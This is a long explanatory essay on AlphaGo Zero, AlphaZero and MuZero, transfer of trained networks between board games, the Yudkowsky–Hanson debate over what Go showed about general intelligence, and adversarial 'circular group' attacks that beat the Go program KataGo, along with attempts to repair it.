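| Training | Human games, then self-play | Self-play, three days for the version above | 44 million games of chess, 24 million of shogi, 21 million of Go | Board games: 1,016 chips per game. Atari: 20 billion frames per game |

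AlphaGo first learned to imitate expert players, and its inputs included Go features that its developers had chosen. AlphaGo Zero used neither expert games nor those features, which started a dispute over how much built-in knowledge such a program needs.

DeepMind had to remove several aids that worked only for Go when it turned AlphaGo Zero into AlphaZero. A Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected, so AlphaGo Zero could turn each training position into eight. This fails in chess, where pawns move in one direction and castling differs between the two sides of the board, so AlphaZero trains without the rotated and reflected copies. It also estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning, because chess games can end in draws. A separate optimisation procedure tuned AlphaGo Zero's search settings, but AlphaZero uses the same settings for chess, shogi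 and Go, apart from the amount of random noise that makes it explore.

Without exploiting the board's symmetry, AlphaZero won 60–40 at Go against a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. Symmetry may still have been useful, because AlphaZero trained for 34 hours on more than 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and that much computation could have made up for not using it.

Silver and colleagues thought chess suited this kind of network less naturally than Go, because the network scans the whole board with the same small pattern detectors. Go's rules are the same at every point and depend on neighbouring stones. In chess, a pawn's options depend on how far it has advanced, and a queen can cross the board in one move. Success at chess is therefore better evidence of the method's breadth than success at another game like Go would have been. The researchers also tried a simpler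 encoding of chess and shogi moves. Training was slightly slower but the final strength was almost identical, so the method did not depend on one carefully chosen encoding.

The claim that AlphaZero plays at a superhuman level rests on matches against other programs, played at one minute per move. Inferring superhuman play from these matches is safe for chess, where programs had been ahead of people for two decades, but less safe for shogi, where the program Elmo had beaten human champions only recently.

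In one of these tests, Silver and colleagues started matches from the 12 openings people play most often, and AlphaZero came out ahead of Stockfish from each. But AlphaZero had also found all 12 openings by itself and played them frequently during self-play. The test therefore measures how widely the chess network's skill extends within its training distribution, and provides little evidence about positions outside it.

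### Learning a model of the game

AlphaZero's search uses the rules for three purposes: to work out the position after each imagined move, to exclude illegal moves, and to recognise the end of the game. MuZero replaces all three with a learned model, which has three parts:

1. The representation function turns what the program observes, such as recent board positions or screen images, into an array of numbers called a hidden state.
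2. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and an imagined action, and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward.
3. The prediction function takes a hidden state and returns a policy and a value.

The search runs as before, but it moves from one hidden state to the next without reconstructing the board. In training, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game, feeds the moves played into the dynamics function, and makes predictions for the current position and the next five steps. It compares the predicted policies with the search probabilities, and the predicted values and rewards with what followed in the game. MuZero's loss is the sum of these errors over all the steps. The loss doesn't require a hidden state to record where the pieces are, so the model only has to retain what helps it predict good moves and results.

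MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained its Go model with about a tenth of a second of search per move, and it still performed as well as AlphaZero did with a perfect simulator when they tested it with up to ten seconds.

The same method set a new record for the average score on Atari, though search helped less than in Go. Scores rose slightly with more simulations per action, up to about 100, and then levelled off, perhaps because the model was less accurate than in Go. Learning from search still mattered during training. When Q-learning, the family of methods that includes DQN, replaced MuZero's training objective in Ms. Pac-Man, the agent learned more slowly and finished with a much lower score, even with the same network size and amount of training, so a training loop designed for Go was useful in a very different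 game.

MuZero still had difficulty with rare and delayed rewards. It scored zero in Montezuma's Revenge and did worse than random play in Skiing.

### What people still supplied

Schrittwieser and colleagues describe MuZero as working without knowledge of the game rules, which is accurate for the moves it imagines inside its search. But the games it learned from ran on ordinary software that contained the full rules. That software supplied the legal moves before each real move, the new position after it, and the result at the end of the game.

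The researchers also supplied some knowledge of the rules through the design of MuZero's inputs. For Go and shogi, the network receives the last eight positions. For chess, they extended this to the last 100 so that it could predict draws correctly. A chess game can be drawn after 50 moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move, and 100 positions cover that span. The researchers did not write this rule into the search, but they used their knowledge of it to choose the network's input.

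The researchers also adapted the method to each type of game. MuZero ran 800 simulations per move with a discount factor of 1 in board games, and 50 simulations with a discount factor of 0.997 in Atari. It also used different methods in the two settings to measure its prediction errors and select stored experience to learn from. These adjustments are modest for such different games, but "the same algorithm" still included some expert choices.

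People supplied the reward in every case, since each game's designers had already decided what counts as success. MuZero learned to predict these rewards but did not choose them.

Unlimited restarts were just as important. AlphaZero began every practice game from a fresh board, and no loss had any lasting consequence. MuZero used 1,000 chips to generate self-play games for each board game. Although it learned its own model of the game, it still needed a simulator to practise in, because the model was trained on games played there.

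A variant called MuZero Reanalyze needs less practice because it goes back to stored games and repeats the search with the latest network to produce new training targets. It trained on 200 million frames per Atari game, a hundredth of the original amount, and its median score was 731% of the human baseline, compared with 2,041% for the full version. This saving, like MEME's, is a gain by Chollet's standard.

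The kinds of task were also limited, since the 2019 experiments all used games that a computer could run quickly and exactly. That version of MuZero had a dynamics function that predicted exactly one next state for each action, so it had no explicit way to represent a dice roll. It also did not directly address games with hidden information, such as poker. Schrittwieser and colleagues hoped that a learned model would allow applications in robotics and industrial control, where no perfect simulator exists, and DeepMind later applied MuZero to video compression.

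### Moving a trained network to another board game

Because DeepMind trained a new network for every game, its results don't show whether the weights from one game are useful in another. The first obstacle to using a Go network for chess is that the two games' positions and moves are described in different forms. According to *General Board Game Concepts* (2021), a network can be transferred between them only if someone can translate one description into the other.

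Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2021) avoided this obstacle in *Transfer of Fully Convolutional Policy-Value Networks Between Games and Game Variants*. Their networks apply small pattern detectors across the whole board from input to policy output, so the same weights work on a board of any size. The games came from Ludii, a system that describes hundreds of board games in one language, which allowed the researchers to match the inputs of different games. For example, the grid that marks the first player's stones has the same role in Hex as in Go. They matched chess-like pieces by name where possible, and otherwise by comparing the descriptions of how they move. When they tested a network on a new game without further training, they set the weights to zero for any input with no counterpart in the old game.

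They trained each network for 20 hours by a method similar to AlphaZero's. They then moved it to a new game and had it play 300 games against a network trained on that game for 20 hours. Afterwards they trained the transferred network on the new game for another 20 hours and tested it again. A win rate of 50% means it played as well as the network trained only on the new game.

The table gives some of the results. In Hex, each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board with a chain of stones. In misère Hex, a player who completes such a chain loses. In Diagonal Hex, chains are made only of diagonal links, which don't count in ordinary Hex. Minishogi is shogi on a 5 by 5 board with fewer pieces. In Gomoku and Connect6, players try to make lines of five and six stones, respectively.

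| Trained on → moved to | Win rate without further training | Win rate after 20 more hours |
|---|---|---|
| Hex, 11×11 board → 19×19 board | 100% | 100% |
| Hex, 19×19 board → 11×11 board | 0% | 45% |
| Hex → misère Hex, both 11×11 | 0% | 98% |
| Minishogi → shogi | 97% | 87% |
| Shogi → minishogi | 0% | 36% |
| Gomoku → Connect6 | 37% | 95% |
| Diagonal Hex → Hex, both 11×11 | 0% | 6% |

The opponents behind the figures of 100% and 97% were probably weak, so the figures are not strong evidence of generalisation. Games on large boards take longer to play and to compute, so a network gets through less training in 20 hours. The 19×19 Hex network won no games on any smaller board. The shogi network lost slightly more than half its games to a network trained only on Hasami Shogi, which has one type of piece and does not let players return captured pieces to the board. Hasami Shogi is unlikely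 to teach much about shogi, so the shogi network had probably learned very little in its 20 hours.

Without further training, the transferred network won more than half its games in 25 of the 150 transfers between variants of the same game, all 25 of them to a larger board. Between different games, this happened in only 2 of 96 transfers, both to shogi, and most win rates were close to zero. Search also helped the transferred networks, running 800 simulations per move under the rules of the new game.

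Networks usually transferred poorly to boards of a different shape. A network trained on an 8×8 square board to play Breakthrough, a game with pawn-like pieces, won 77% of its games on a 10×10 square board but at most 3% on hexagonal boards.

Misère Hex is a cleaner test of transfer than most because only the winning condition changes. The Hex network had learned to build the chain that now loses the game, and it lost every time. After 20 hours of retraining, it won 98% of its games against the network that had trained only on misère Hex. Its knowledge of how chains form was apparently still useful once retraining had changed how it used that knowledge. The network from the 19×19 board won only 3% after the same retraining, so earlier training can help only if the network learned something from it.

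The comparison after retraining also favours the transferred networks, since they had 40 hours of training in total and their opponents had 20. It shows whether an existing network is a better starting point than random weights. Testing whether practice at the old game is as valuable as practice at the new one would require comparing the transferred networks with networks trained on the new game for all 40 hours.

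Chance also makes these results hard to interpret. A network that moved from Squava, another line-making game, to Connect6 won 94% of its games after retraining. When Soemers and colleagues repeated the experiment with networks of equal size, the figure fell to 41%. With the same change, the figure for a transfer from Yavalath, a similar game, rose from 43% to 70%. Network size alone can hardly explain changes in opposite directions, so differences between training runs may account for much of both.

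Transfer from Diagonal Hex to Hex hurt performance on several board sizes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. On the 11×11 board, the transferred network had twice as much training as its opponent and still won only 6% of its games. On the 13×13 board, a network transferred from 13×13 Diagonal Hex won none. Researchers call this negative transfer, meaning that the old weights are a worse starting point than random ones. Soemers and colleagues suggest that the rules for connecting stones may differ too much. The value estimates may also have been badly wrong at the start, because draws are common in some versions of Diagonal Hex and impossible in Hex.

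A journal version followed in 2023. Soemers, Mella and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a General Transfer Approach for Policy-Value Networks*, summarise it and again report many successes along with some negative transfer. They count a win rate substantially above zero without further training as some degree of success. That is a reasonable standard for showing that anything carried over, but a low one for a usable player. The matching still relied on rules written by people, but these covered the whole Ludii system, by then more than 1,000 games, so nobody had to write new rules for each pair of games.

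None of these experiments tested a superhuman network. The networks were small, their training was short, and the researchers measured them only against each other. The results therefore do not show whether a network of AlphaZero's strength would have learned more that is useful elsewhere or specialised further in its own game.

Retraining from scratch is more dependable. *Deep Learning for General Game Playing with Ludii and Polygames* (Soemers, Mella and colleagues, 2021) connects Ludii to an AlphaZero-like training program that works out the right inputs and outputs for any game in the system. Someone still has to describe the rules in Ludii's language, but no one has to supply strategy or design a network for each game. Training starts each time with random weights, so nothing learned in another game can harm play.

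Training from scratch has to be repeated for every new game, but it has become cheaper. Jang says that a few thousand dollars of rented computing can now produce a strong Go program, which once took a DeepMind team and millions of dollars. For a closed game with a fast simulator, there is less and less reason to risk starting from another game's network. The case for transfer is stronger where practice is slow or expensive, but the board-game experiments did not test it under those conditions.

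## The dispute over what AlphaGo Zero showed about general intelligence

After three days of training on its own games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the program that had defeated Lee Sedol. People accepted the result but disagreed, and still disagree, about whether it is evidence of anything beyond board games.

As an argument, the case for a broad reading goes like this:

1. Experts thought that strong Go play required intuition. The game has far too many continuations to calculate, and good players often can't explain why a move is good.
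2. A simple learning method reached superhuman strength at Go without studying a single human game.
3. Nearly the same method went on to master chess and shogi, so it did not depend on some peculiarity of Go.
4. If a simple method can acquire skills that people put down to intuition and centuries of study, similar methods can probably acquire other skills that seem to need them.
5. Therefore simple methods may reach broad competence, with no separate body of expert knowledge for each task.

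Everything before the word "if" describes what had already happened, though there is some dispute over the word "simple". The conditional is a prediction about tasks on which nobody had tried the method, and most of the criticism concerns that prediction.

### Yudkowsky's claims and Hanson's reply

The best-known version of the argument came out of a debate in late 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. They debated whether a single AI system might "foom", meaning go from modest ability to far beyond anything else within weeks or hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* collects their exchange. Hanson expected powerful AI to come from accumulated knowledge and thousands of specialised parts, made by many firms that trade with each other. Yudkowsky expected a few insights into architecture,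 the basic design of the system, to matter more.

In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (October 2017), Yudkowsky called AlphaGo Zero "an element of evidence" for his side of the debate. DeepMind did not announce AlphaZero until two months later, so he had only Go to reason from.

As evidence of AlphaGo Zero's simplicity, Yudkowsky pointed out that DeepMind had removed the original AlphaGo's second network, hand-made features and training on expert games. He argued that if Hanson's theory were right, adapting AI to a new domain would take components from across a market, and no single laboratory would get far ahead. Yet DeepMind had pulled ahead on its own, largely with existing ideas. He thought that if others could not copy the program at once, they lacked Google's specialised chips, DeepMind's skill in making those ideas work, or both.

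He pointed out that within two years Go programs had gone from never threatening a professional to being so far ahead that DeepMind had more or less stopped playing them against humans. His case for foom had rested mostly on systems that improve their own design. No Go program did that, so he concluded that capability can jump without it. He added that he would have lost money betting against progress this fast.

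Yudkowsky had said in the earlier debate that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap," and he thought Go had proved him right. Players had built up opening patterns and tactics over centuries, and experts taught them to children from an early age. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better. As Yudkowsky understood Hanson's theory, such accumulated knowledge was supposed to be the main barrier to rapid gains.

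Yudkowsky granted that Go is a closed system that allows self-play, and that AlphaGo was clearly not a general AI. But he argued that if AI progress had to be slow, domain-specific and dependent on a large market even after someone discovered what makes people so general, then progress in Go, made without that discovery, should not have looked as it did. He said Hanson's side now needed to assume that the world outside Go contains facts that are very hard to learn, even for a machine that gets through centuries of human-style learning in three days, and he invited them to write that assumption down.

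The three days are more impressive as a measure of computing than of learning. At ten games a day, a person would need more than 5,700 years to play AlphaZero's 21 million training games of Go. The program could play them in hours because a Go game takes very little computation to simulate and thousands of chips can play at once. A robot that has to wait for a real cup to fall can't speed up its practice this way, so Yudkowsky's figure for speed depends on Go being a closed system, which he mentions only as a concession.

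Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero belongs to a family of simple, general tools that computer scientists have been adding to for decades. The family includes list-sorting methods and linear regression, a standard way of predicting one quantity from others. Each tool gives superhuman performance on some tasks in many fields, but together they have not come close to a system that could do most of the work in an economy. He expected researchers to find more such tools and saw no reason to think AlphaGo Zero was the last they would need.

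In his view, the experience of software developers suggests the opposite. They have plenty of simple tools but still solve most problems with complicated combinations of them, and managing that complexity is usually the hard part. Anyone who wants to know how complex a broad system must be should therefore look at broad systems, of which the human brain is arguably one. On this view, a single capable program that happens to use mainly one simple tool is hardly evidence either way.

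Hanson is right about scope, but his count of tools overlooks how much simpler AlphaGo Zero was than earlier Go programs, which were complicated combinations of the kind he describes. DeepMind removed most of the parts and got a stronger player. The theory that performance comes from accumulated detail did not lead anyone to predict this, at least for Go, though Go may be unusually well suited to simple methods.

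### Why Go suits a simple method

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018), the computer scientist Pedro Domingos doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would generalise readily, since "games are a very, very unusual thing". In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, thought the results supported a claim about "perfect knowledge, two-player, zero-sum, deterministic, discrete games", and that the method would become less effective the further a task was from these. Self-play with tree search relies on each of these properties. The researchers Quanta interviewed added two more requirements, an exact simulator and an unambiguous goal.

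| Property of Go | How the method uses it | A task that lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Both players see the whole board | The search starts from the true position | Negotiating a business deal, where each side hides its limits |
| Nothing happens by chance | Each move leads to exactly one new position | Investing in shares |
| The rules give an exact, fast simulator | The program plays millions of practice games that match real ones | Screwing on a bottle cap with a robot hand |
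| The rules decide who won | Every game ends with a correct training signal | Driving a passenger through traffic, where speed must be weighed against law and safety |
| One player's gain is the other's loss | A copy of the program is always a suitable opponent | Forming a coalition, where partners can gain together |
| Each turn offers a few hundred separate moves | The network gives each move its own probability | Guiding a surgical instrument, which can move by any small amount |

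Domingos was especially concerned with goals. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to engage people, and by his account racist insults engaged them best. Microsoft withdrew Tay in less than a day. A Go program that maximises its score does exactly what its developers want, so success at Go gives them no practice in choosing a goal that matches their intentions, which is what went wrong with Tay.

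Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was cautious about its results even though he had good reason to advertise their breadth. In a December 2018 interview quoted in Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, he called board games "quite easy in some ways" because their rules determine the result of each move, which a program can readily learn to predict. He described the real world as much harder to figure out, though a program must do so to plan there. Within a year of the interview, MuZero had learned to make such predictions, but for board games and Atari, where his remark suggested this would be feasible.

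None of these properties is essential. Poker players can't see their opponents' cards, yet in January 2017 the program Libratus finished $1.7 million ahead of four professionals after 20 days of play. AI had not yet mastered StarCraft II, a war video game in which players see only the areas around their own forces, when Quanta's article appeared in February 2018, but a DeepMind agent reached the game's top league the following year.

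Each of these successes required additional machinery, however. Marcus noted that DeepStack, another strong poker program, needed built-in structures related to but different from AlphaZero's. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review of the two men's predictions, the StarCraft agent needed to learn from human games first. If every missing property requires another component, and some of those components are human knowledge, the route from Go to broad competence looks more like Hanson's than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's reading remains tenable if a few additions cover most tasks.

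### What DeepMind built in

Marcus also attacked the premise that the method was simple. DeepMind's paper on AlphaGo Zero claimed that the program started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. He tested the claim against a scheme of his own:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for the algorithms a system starts with, r for its built-in ways of representing things, k for its built-in knowledge and e for its experience. A blank slate would have r and k at zero and a close to zero, and would get everything else from experience. The scheme separates a, r and k, which Chollet's formula adds together as priors.

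DeepMind's programmers built a good deal into AlphaGo Zero before it began training. They supplied the tree search, the rules and the layout of the board. They also chose convolutional layers, which apply the same pattern detectors all over the board, and a way of exploiting Go's symmetries. Many of the team knew Go well, including Fan Hui, a former European champion. Yudkowsky describes the program as "built entirely out of neural nets", whereas Marcus calls it a hybrid because the network works inside a hand-written search procedure of a much older kind.

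DQN, the Atari program, was closer to a blank slate, with no built-in rules, search or game-specific representations. Marcus suspected that DQN would have failed at Go, and inferred that AlphaGo Zero's success came partly from its extra structure. He had no experiment to support this, but the inference is plausible because searching ahead matters far more in Go than in most Atari games.

Marcus did not think people are born with what was built into AlphaGo Zero, such as Monte Carlo tree search and the dimensions of a Go board. A person who knows Go can say whether a position is symmetrical, work out how to lose territory on purpose, or play on a board of another size. AlphaGo Zero could do none of these unless its developers changed it, and Marcus saw no evidence that it could apply what it had learned to another game.

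Marcus thought that a single system for both Atari and board games would probably need more built-in machinery than either kind of program had used alone. MuZero, published the next year, was a fair test because it handled both, and it only partly supported him. DeepMind did add machinery by giving the tree search a learned model, but that model replaced game-specific knowledge.

Yudkowsky can accept most of Marcus's inventory. He had claimed that AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors, which it could be without being a blank slate. Tree search is also no more specific to Go than to chess. Their main disagreement is about other kinds of task. Marcus expected each to have its own requirements, such as operations on syntactic trees for language, geometric building blocks for understanding scenes, and some grasp of other minds for social problems. At a debate in October 2017, he had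 listed ten candidates for AI to start with, including objects, causality and the ability to weigh costs against benefits. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, answered that none of the ten had to be innate. Marcus conceded that nobody had searched systematically for the kinds of built-in knowledge that help across many problems, so his case for such knowledge was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind's wording.

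### How far Go should move an estimate

A small calculation shows where the two sides come apart. Suppose that, before Go fell, someone gave a probability of 0.2 to the hypothesis that AlphaGo Zero's method can become general, meaning that developers could extend it to most of the intellectual tasks people do. If it can, it very probably masters Go as well, say with probability 0.9. Let q be the probability that a narrow method, one that can't become general, would master Go anyway. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

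P(general, given Go) = (0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × q)

With q = 0.1, the probability rises from 0.2 to 0.18 ÷ 0.26, or 0.69, which makes the hypothesis more likely than not. With q = 0.6, it rises only to 0.18 ÷ 0.66, or 0.27. With q = 0.9, it stays at 0.2, because narrow methods would be just as likely to succeed.

The other conditional probability matters much less. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.7 only reduces the final probability from 0.69 to 0.64. The starting probability of 0.2 does matter, but people disagreed about it before AlphaGo Zero. How far the result should change their estimates depends on the ratio of 0.9 to q, and reasonable people can differ over q by a factor of six.

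Neither Yudkowsky nor Hanson gave numbers, but their arguments fit the two cases. The old belief that Go demands intuition is a reason for a low q. Hanson's family of simple tools is a reason for a high q, since these are narrow methods that beat people at particular tasks. Every row of the table above is also a reason for a higher q, because each describes a way in which Go is easier for a machine than it looks to a person. Chollet gave another reason when he told Quanta Magazine that humans are not very good at games. Yudkowsky would agree, but he used this weakness to argue that human knowledge is no barrier, while Chollet took it to mean that beating humans is a low bar.

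A machine's mastery of Go is also evidence about q. Someone who thinks q is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.6 should raise the probability of 0.6 from 0.5 to 0.72, because a machine was more likely to master Go if q was 0.6. The probability that the method can become general still rises, but only to 0.39.

Examining the winning program strengthens this effect. People had set q low because they could not imagine strong Go play without flexible judgement, but the network played superbly and could do nothing else. This removes the main reason for thinking that narrow methods would fail at Go. It does not prove that the method is narrow, since the same algorithm might still train something broad.

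Success at chess and shogi adds little evidence that the method can become general, because a narrow method that has mastered Go has a good chance at other games with the same properties. Suppose that chance is 0.8, against 0.95 for a method that can become general. Someone who put the probability that the method can become general at 0.27 after Go should then raise it to 0.31. Success at a task from the right-hand column of the table would have been much stronger evidence, because a narrow method would be much less likely to manage it.

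The history of AI also suggests a high q. In a written exchange with Yudkowsky in September 2021, the AI researcher Richard Ngo observed that systems had met one grand challenge after another while being much less general than people had expected would be necessary. Chess had once seemed the peak of human reasoning, but the program that solved it was useless for almost anything else. Go took more flexible learning algorithms, but the trained players were nowhere near generalising. Ngo said the same of StarCraft, Dota and predicting how proteins fold. He expected AI to surpass people at theorem proving, programming and many kinds of science before it became general.

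By this record, people have repeatedly underestimated what narrow systems can do, so anyone setting q for the next challenge should start higher than feels natural. A defender of the argument from Go can reply that the methods grew broader even though the trained systems stayed narrow. Deep Blue's method was of little use outside chess, while AlphaZero's needed only new rules and a new encoding to learn another game. Ngo's observation therefore weakens the inference from skill to flexible intelligence more than it weakens the hope that learning methods will keep getting broader.

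### Language models and the two readings

Hanson had asked for evidence from broad systems, and language models began to provide it. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had a fairly plain architecture but could write, translate and answer questions on almost any subject. In a chat of early September 2021, published by MIRI, Yudkowsky said it had been "very unpleasantly surprising" how little architectural complexity a system needs before it starts to generalise, and how quickly such systems improve with more computation. In his exchange with Ngo, he claimed that events had turned out even further from Hanson's view than he had argued. He said Hanson's theory implied that nothing like GPT-3 should exist, because under that theory each domain would need its own training.

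However, he did not regard GPT-3 as a general intelligence. He described it to Ngo as an interaction among a great many shallow memorised patterns, and suspected that making such models larger would not be enough to make them general. Ngo disagreed with such a sharp distinction between memorising and understanding. He argued that a system that has to memorise more and more patterns starts to represent them abstractly, and so gradually comes to understand them.

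In *Foom Update*, Hanson granted that systems with relatively simple architectures had performed impressively on a very wide range of tasks, and that architecture seemed to matter substantially. But he noted that these systems had done almost nothing to improve themselves, and that the best was not much better than the second or third best, which he would not expect if one project were about to pull far ahead of the rest of the world. He considered them only weak evidence about far more advanced AI, which he still thought was a long way off. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, Hanson (2023) still considered techniques that broadly improve abilities to be rare.

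The review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* questions whether either man can claim the result. It found no clear prediction by Yudkowsky in the debate that simple architectures would generalise across many domains. He had predicted that a few deep insights, perhaps ten, separated existing AI from human level, which is a claim about the discoveries needed, not the simplicity of the finished system. He also considered algorithms much more important than computing power, and guessed that a desktop computer of 2008 could run a mind about as capable as a person's. Hanson had stressed hardware. The review gives Hanson a slight lead overall, though several commenters judged the same predictions in Yudkowsky's favour.

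*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* contrasts AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, with GPT-4, which was trained on a significant fraction of everything people have written and whose abilities depend heavily on that text. If the broadest systems are the ones that matter, the main ingredient so far has been the accumulated content that Hanson valued. Language models also count against Marcus, because they learned to handle grammar without the operations on syntactic trees that he thought language would require, though they needed vastly more text than any child hears.

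The conclusion that simple methods may reach broad competence looks much more plausible than it did in 2017, though not for the reasons the argument gave. Like AlphaGo Zero, GPT-3 combined a large neural network with few hand-made parts and a great deal of computation, but it had no opponent, no search and no game to win. It also learned from text that people had written, so its breadth supports the inference from Go that simple architectures can achieve a great deal, but not the inference that machines would no longer need human knowledge.

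The inference from mastering a game to general intelligence has a poor record, so even a true conclusion could be luck. In the 1990s Gerald Tesauro of IBM built a backgammon program that learned by playing itself, reached the level of human experts and found unorthodox strategies. Nearly the same argument could have been made about that program as about AlphaGo Zero, yet no broad system followed for two decades. IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 by handling wordplay and searching documents, skills that seem closer to ordinary work than Go does. Seven years later, Quanta reported that Watson's medical successor was having difficulty with cancer treatment. A defender of the inference can fairly reply that Watson did not use a simple method, and that Tesauro's idea did eventually lead to further progress once computers were fast enough.

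Language models don't settle the calculation about Go either, because its hypothesis was about AlphaGo Zero's own method, and language models learn differently. Even if the hypothesis did cover them, a single outcome would be weak evidence about who had the better q. Similarly, one wet day hardly shows whether a forecaster who gave a 69% chance of rain knew more than one who gave 27%.

Developers have run a closer test by taking a language model already trained on human text and training it further by trial and error. The Dwarkesh Podcast presents AlphaGo as the cleanest worked example of the "primitives of intelligence", which it lists as search, learning from experience and self-play, and as a guide to how more general systems might learn. It also notes that, unlike AlphaGo, reinforcement learning on a language model in its simplest form has no tree search to guide it and has to identify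 which of more than 100,000 tokens (the word fragments the model writes) led to a right answer.

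## A weakness in superhuman Go programs: failure on unusual positions of the same game

Both sides of the argument about AlphaGo Zero assumed that programs like it had mastered Go. Researchers can test that assumption within Go by using positions that self-play rarely produces.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) used a learning algorithm to search for such positions against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does, and chooses moves by network-guided tree search. The depth of this search is measured in visits, the number of simulations KataGo runs before each move. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is superhuman above 128 visits.

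### An opponent trained to beat one program

The researchers trained a second program, the attacker, solely to beat KataGo. KataGo's weights stayed frozen, and the attacker learned only from its own moves. The attacker could query KataGo's network but not inspect its weights. When searching ahead, it used the network to predict KataGo's replies, so its plans exploited KataGo's habits. Training started against an old, weak version of KataGo because the attacker would have learned little from losing every game to a strong one. Whenever the attacker began to win, the researchers switched its opponent to a stronger version or one with more search.

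The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo, playing without search, to pass too early and end the game while behind on points. When it passed, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early and trained another attacker, which exploited a more serious weakness. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a setting far stronger than any human player. Training this attacker took 10–14% as much computing as training KataGo, depending on the estimate.

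The attacker plays poor Go by ordinary standards. A novice on the research team beat it, and it settled at around 17 kyu, a beginner's rank, after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server. Its 97% win rate against KataGo must therefore come from something other than general strength. A stronger program could have won as often without revealing any particular gap in KataGo's knowledge.

### The circular group

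Go players take turns placing stones on the points of a grid. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A group is alive if its owner can always prevent this, usually because it encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, that the opponent can't fill. If nothing can save the group, it is dead, even while its stones are still on the board.

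The attacker begins by placing a small group that looks dead, often four stones in a square. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring. Over the next hundred moves or so, the attacker encloses the ring from outside, and it starts to run out of liberties. KataGo could usually save the ring by capturing the small group in the middle, but it plays elsewhere until the attacker captures the entire ring and wins.

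In one game that Wang and colleagues analysed, KataGo could have saved its ring of stones as late as move 188. They thought that a person who had played for only a few months might have seen how to do it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often drops only one move before the capture.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suspects that the network passes information from stone to stone around the ring and can't detect when it has returned to the start. It would then count the same liberties several times and rate the ring as very safe. The researchers tested whether the ring shape was responsible by changing the colour of one stone to break the loop. In one position from a real game, this changed the score by at most a point and didn't affect the best moves or the fate of any group, but KataGo's evaluation changed dramatically.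 The ring itself therefore causes the network's error, though the test doesn't show that miscounted liberties are the reason.

### Deeper search, other programs and a human attacker

More search did not remove the weakness, although a program that looks far enough ahead will find the capture. At 10 million visits per move, which take over an hour on a powerful home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. When given a billion visits on five positions from games it had lost at one million, it chose a losing move in all five.

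The network guides the search, so if the network rates the ring as safe, the search is unlikely to explore moves that would save it. Searching more reduced the problem. In 8 of 10 positions that KataGo had misplayed with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move with 500,000. But as the attacker trained against deeper search, it learned to set traps that became inescapable more moves before the capture.

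Without retraining, the attacker also won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These rates are low, but a player of beginner's strength should win no games. The attacker was at a disadvantage because it planned as if its opponent were KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, provided better evidence that the programs share the weakness. He studied the attacker's games, then played without computer help. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program on the public server, and won again after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an enormous advantage. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits each. Other people have since used the method against several more programs, including Tencent's FineArt.

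A training algorithm, not Pelrine, discovered the flaw. Professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited it. Pelrine's wins show that a person can understand the flaw as a general idea, which is to get the program to build a ring and then surround the ring. A fixed sequence of moves would have failed as soon as the opponent replied differently. He learned the idea from records of games against KataGo and made it work against programs with other weights, so he generalised on the kind of position where the networks had failed to.

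### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, Wu started a small share of KataGo's self-play games from ring positions, 0.08% at first and later a few tenths of a percent. KataGo soon stopped losing to the original attacker, provided it used some search. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested whether this training also protected KataGo against new attackers. The table includes two earlier results from Wang and colleagues for comparison.

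| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, June 2022, before any repair | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 4,096 | 75% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Go program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% |

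Each repair to KataGo worked against the attackers it was designed for and failed against the next. The rows do not show that KataGo became easier to beat between 2023 and 2024, because each version faced a different attacker. In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacker that had won 65% of its games. Against the May 2024 version, that attacker won only 3%. The researchers then adapted an older attacker to the new version, using less than 1% of the computing that had gone into KataGo, and it won 75% of its games. The adapted attacker still attacked a ring, but a larger and more oblong one.

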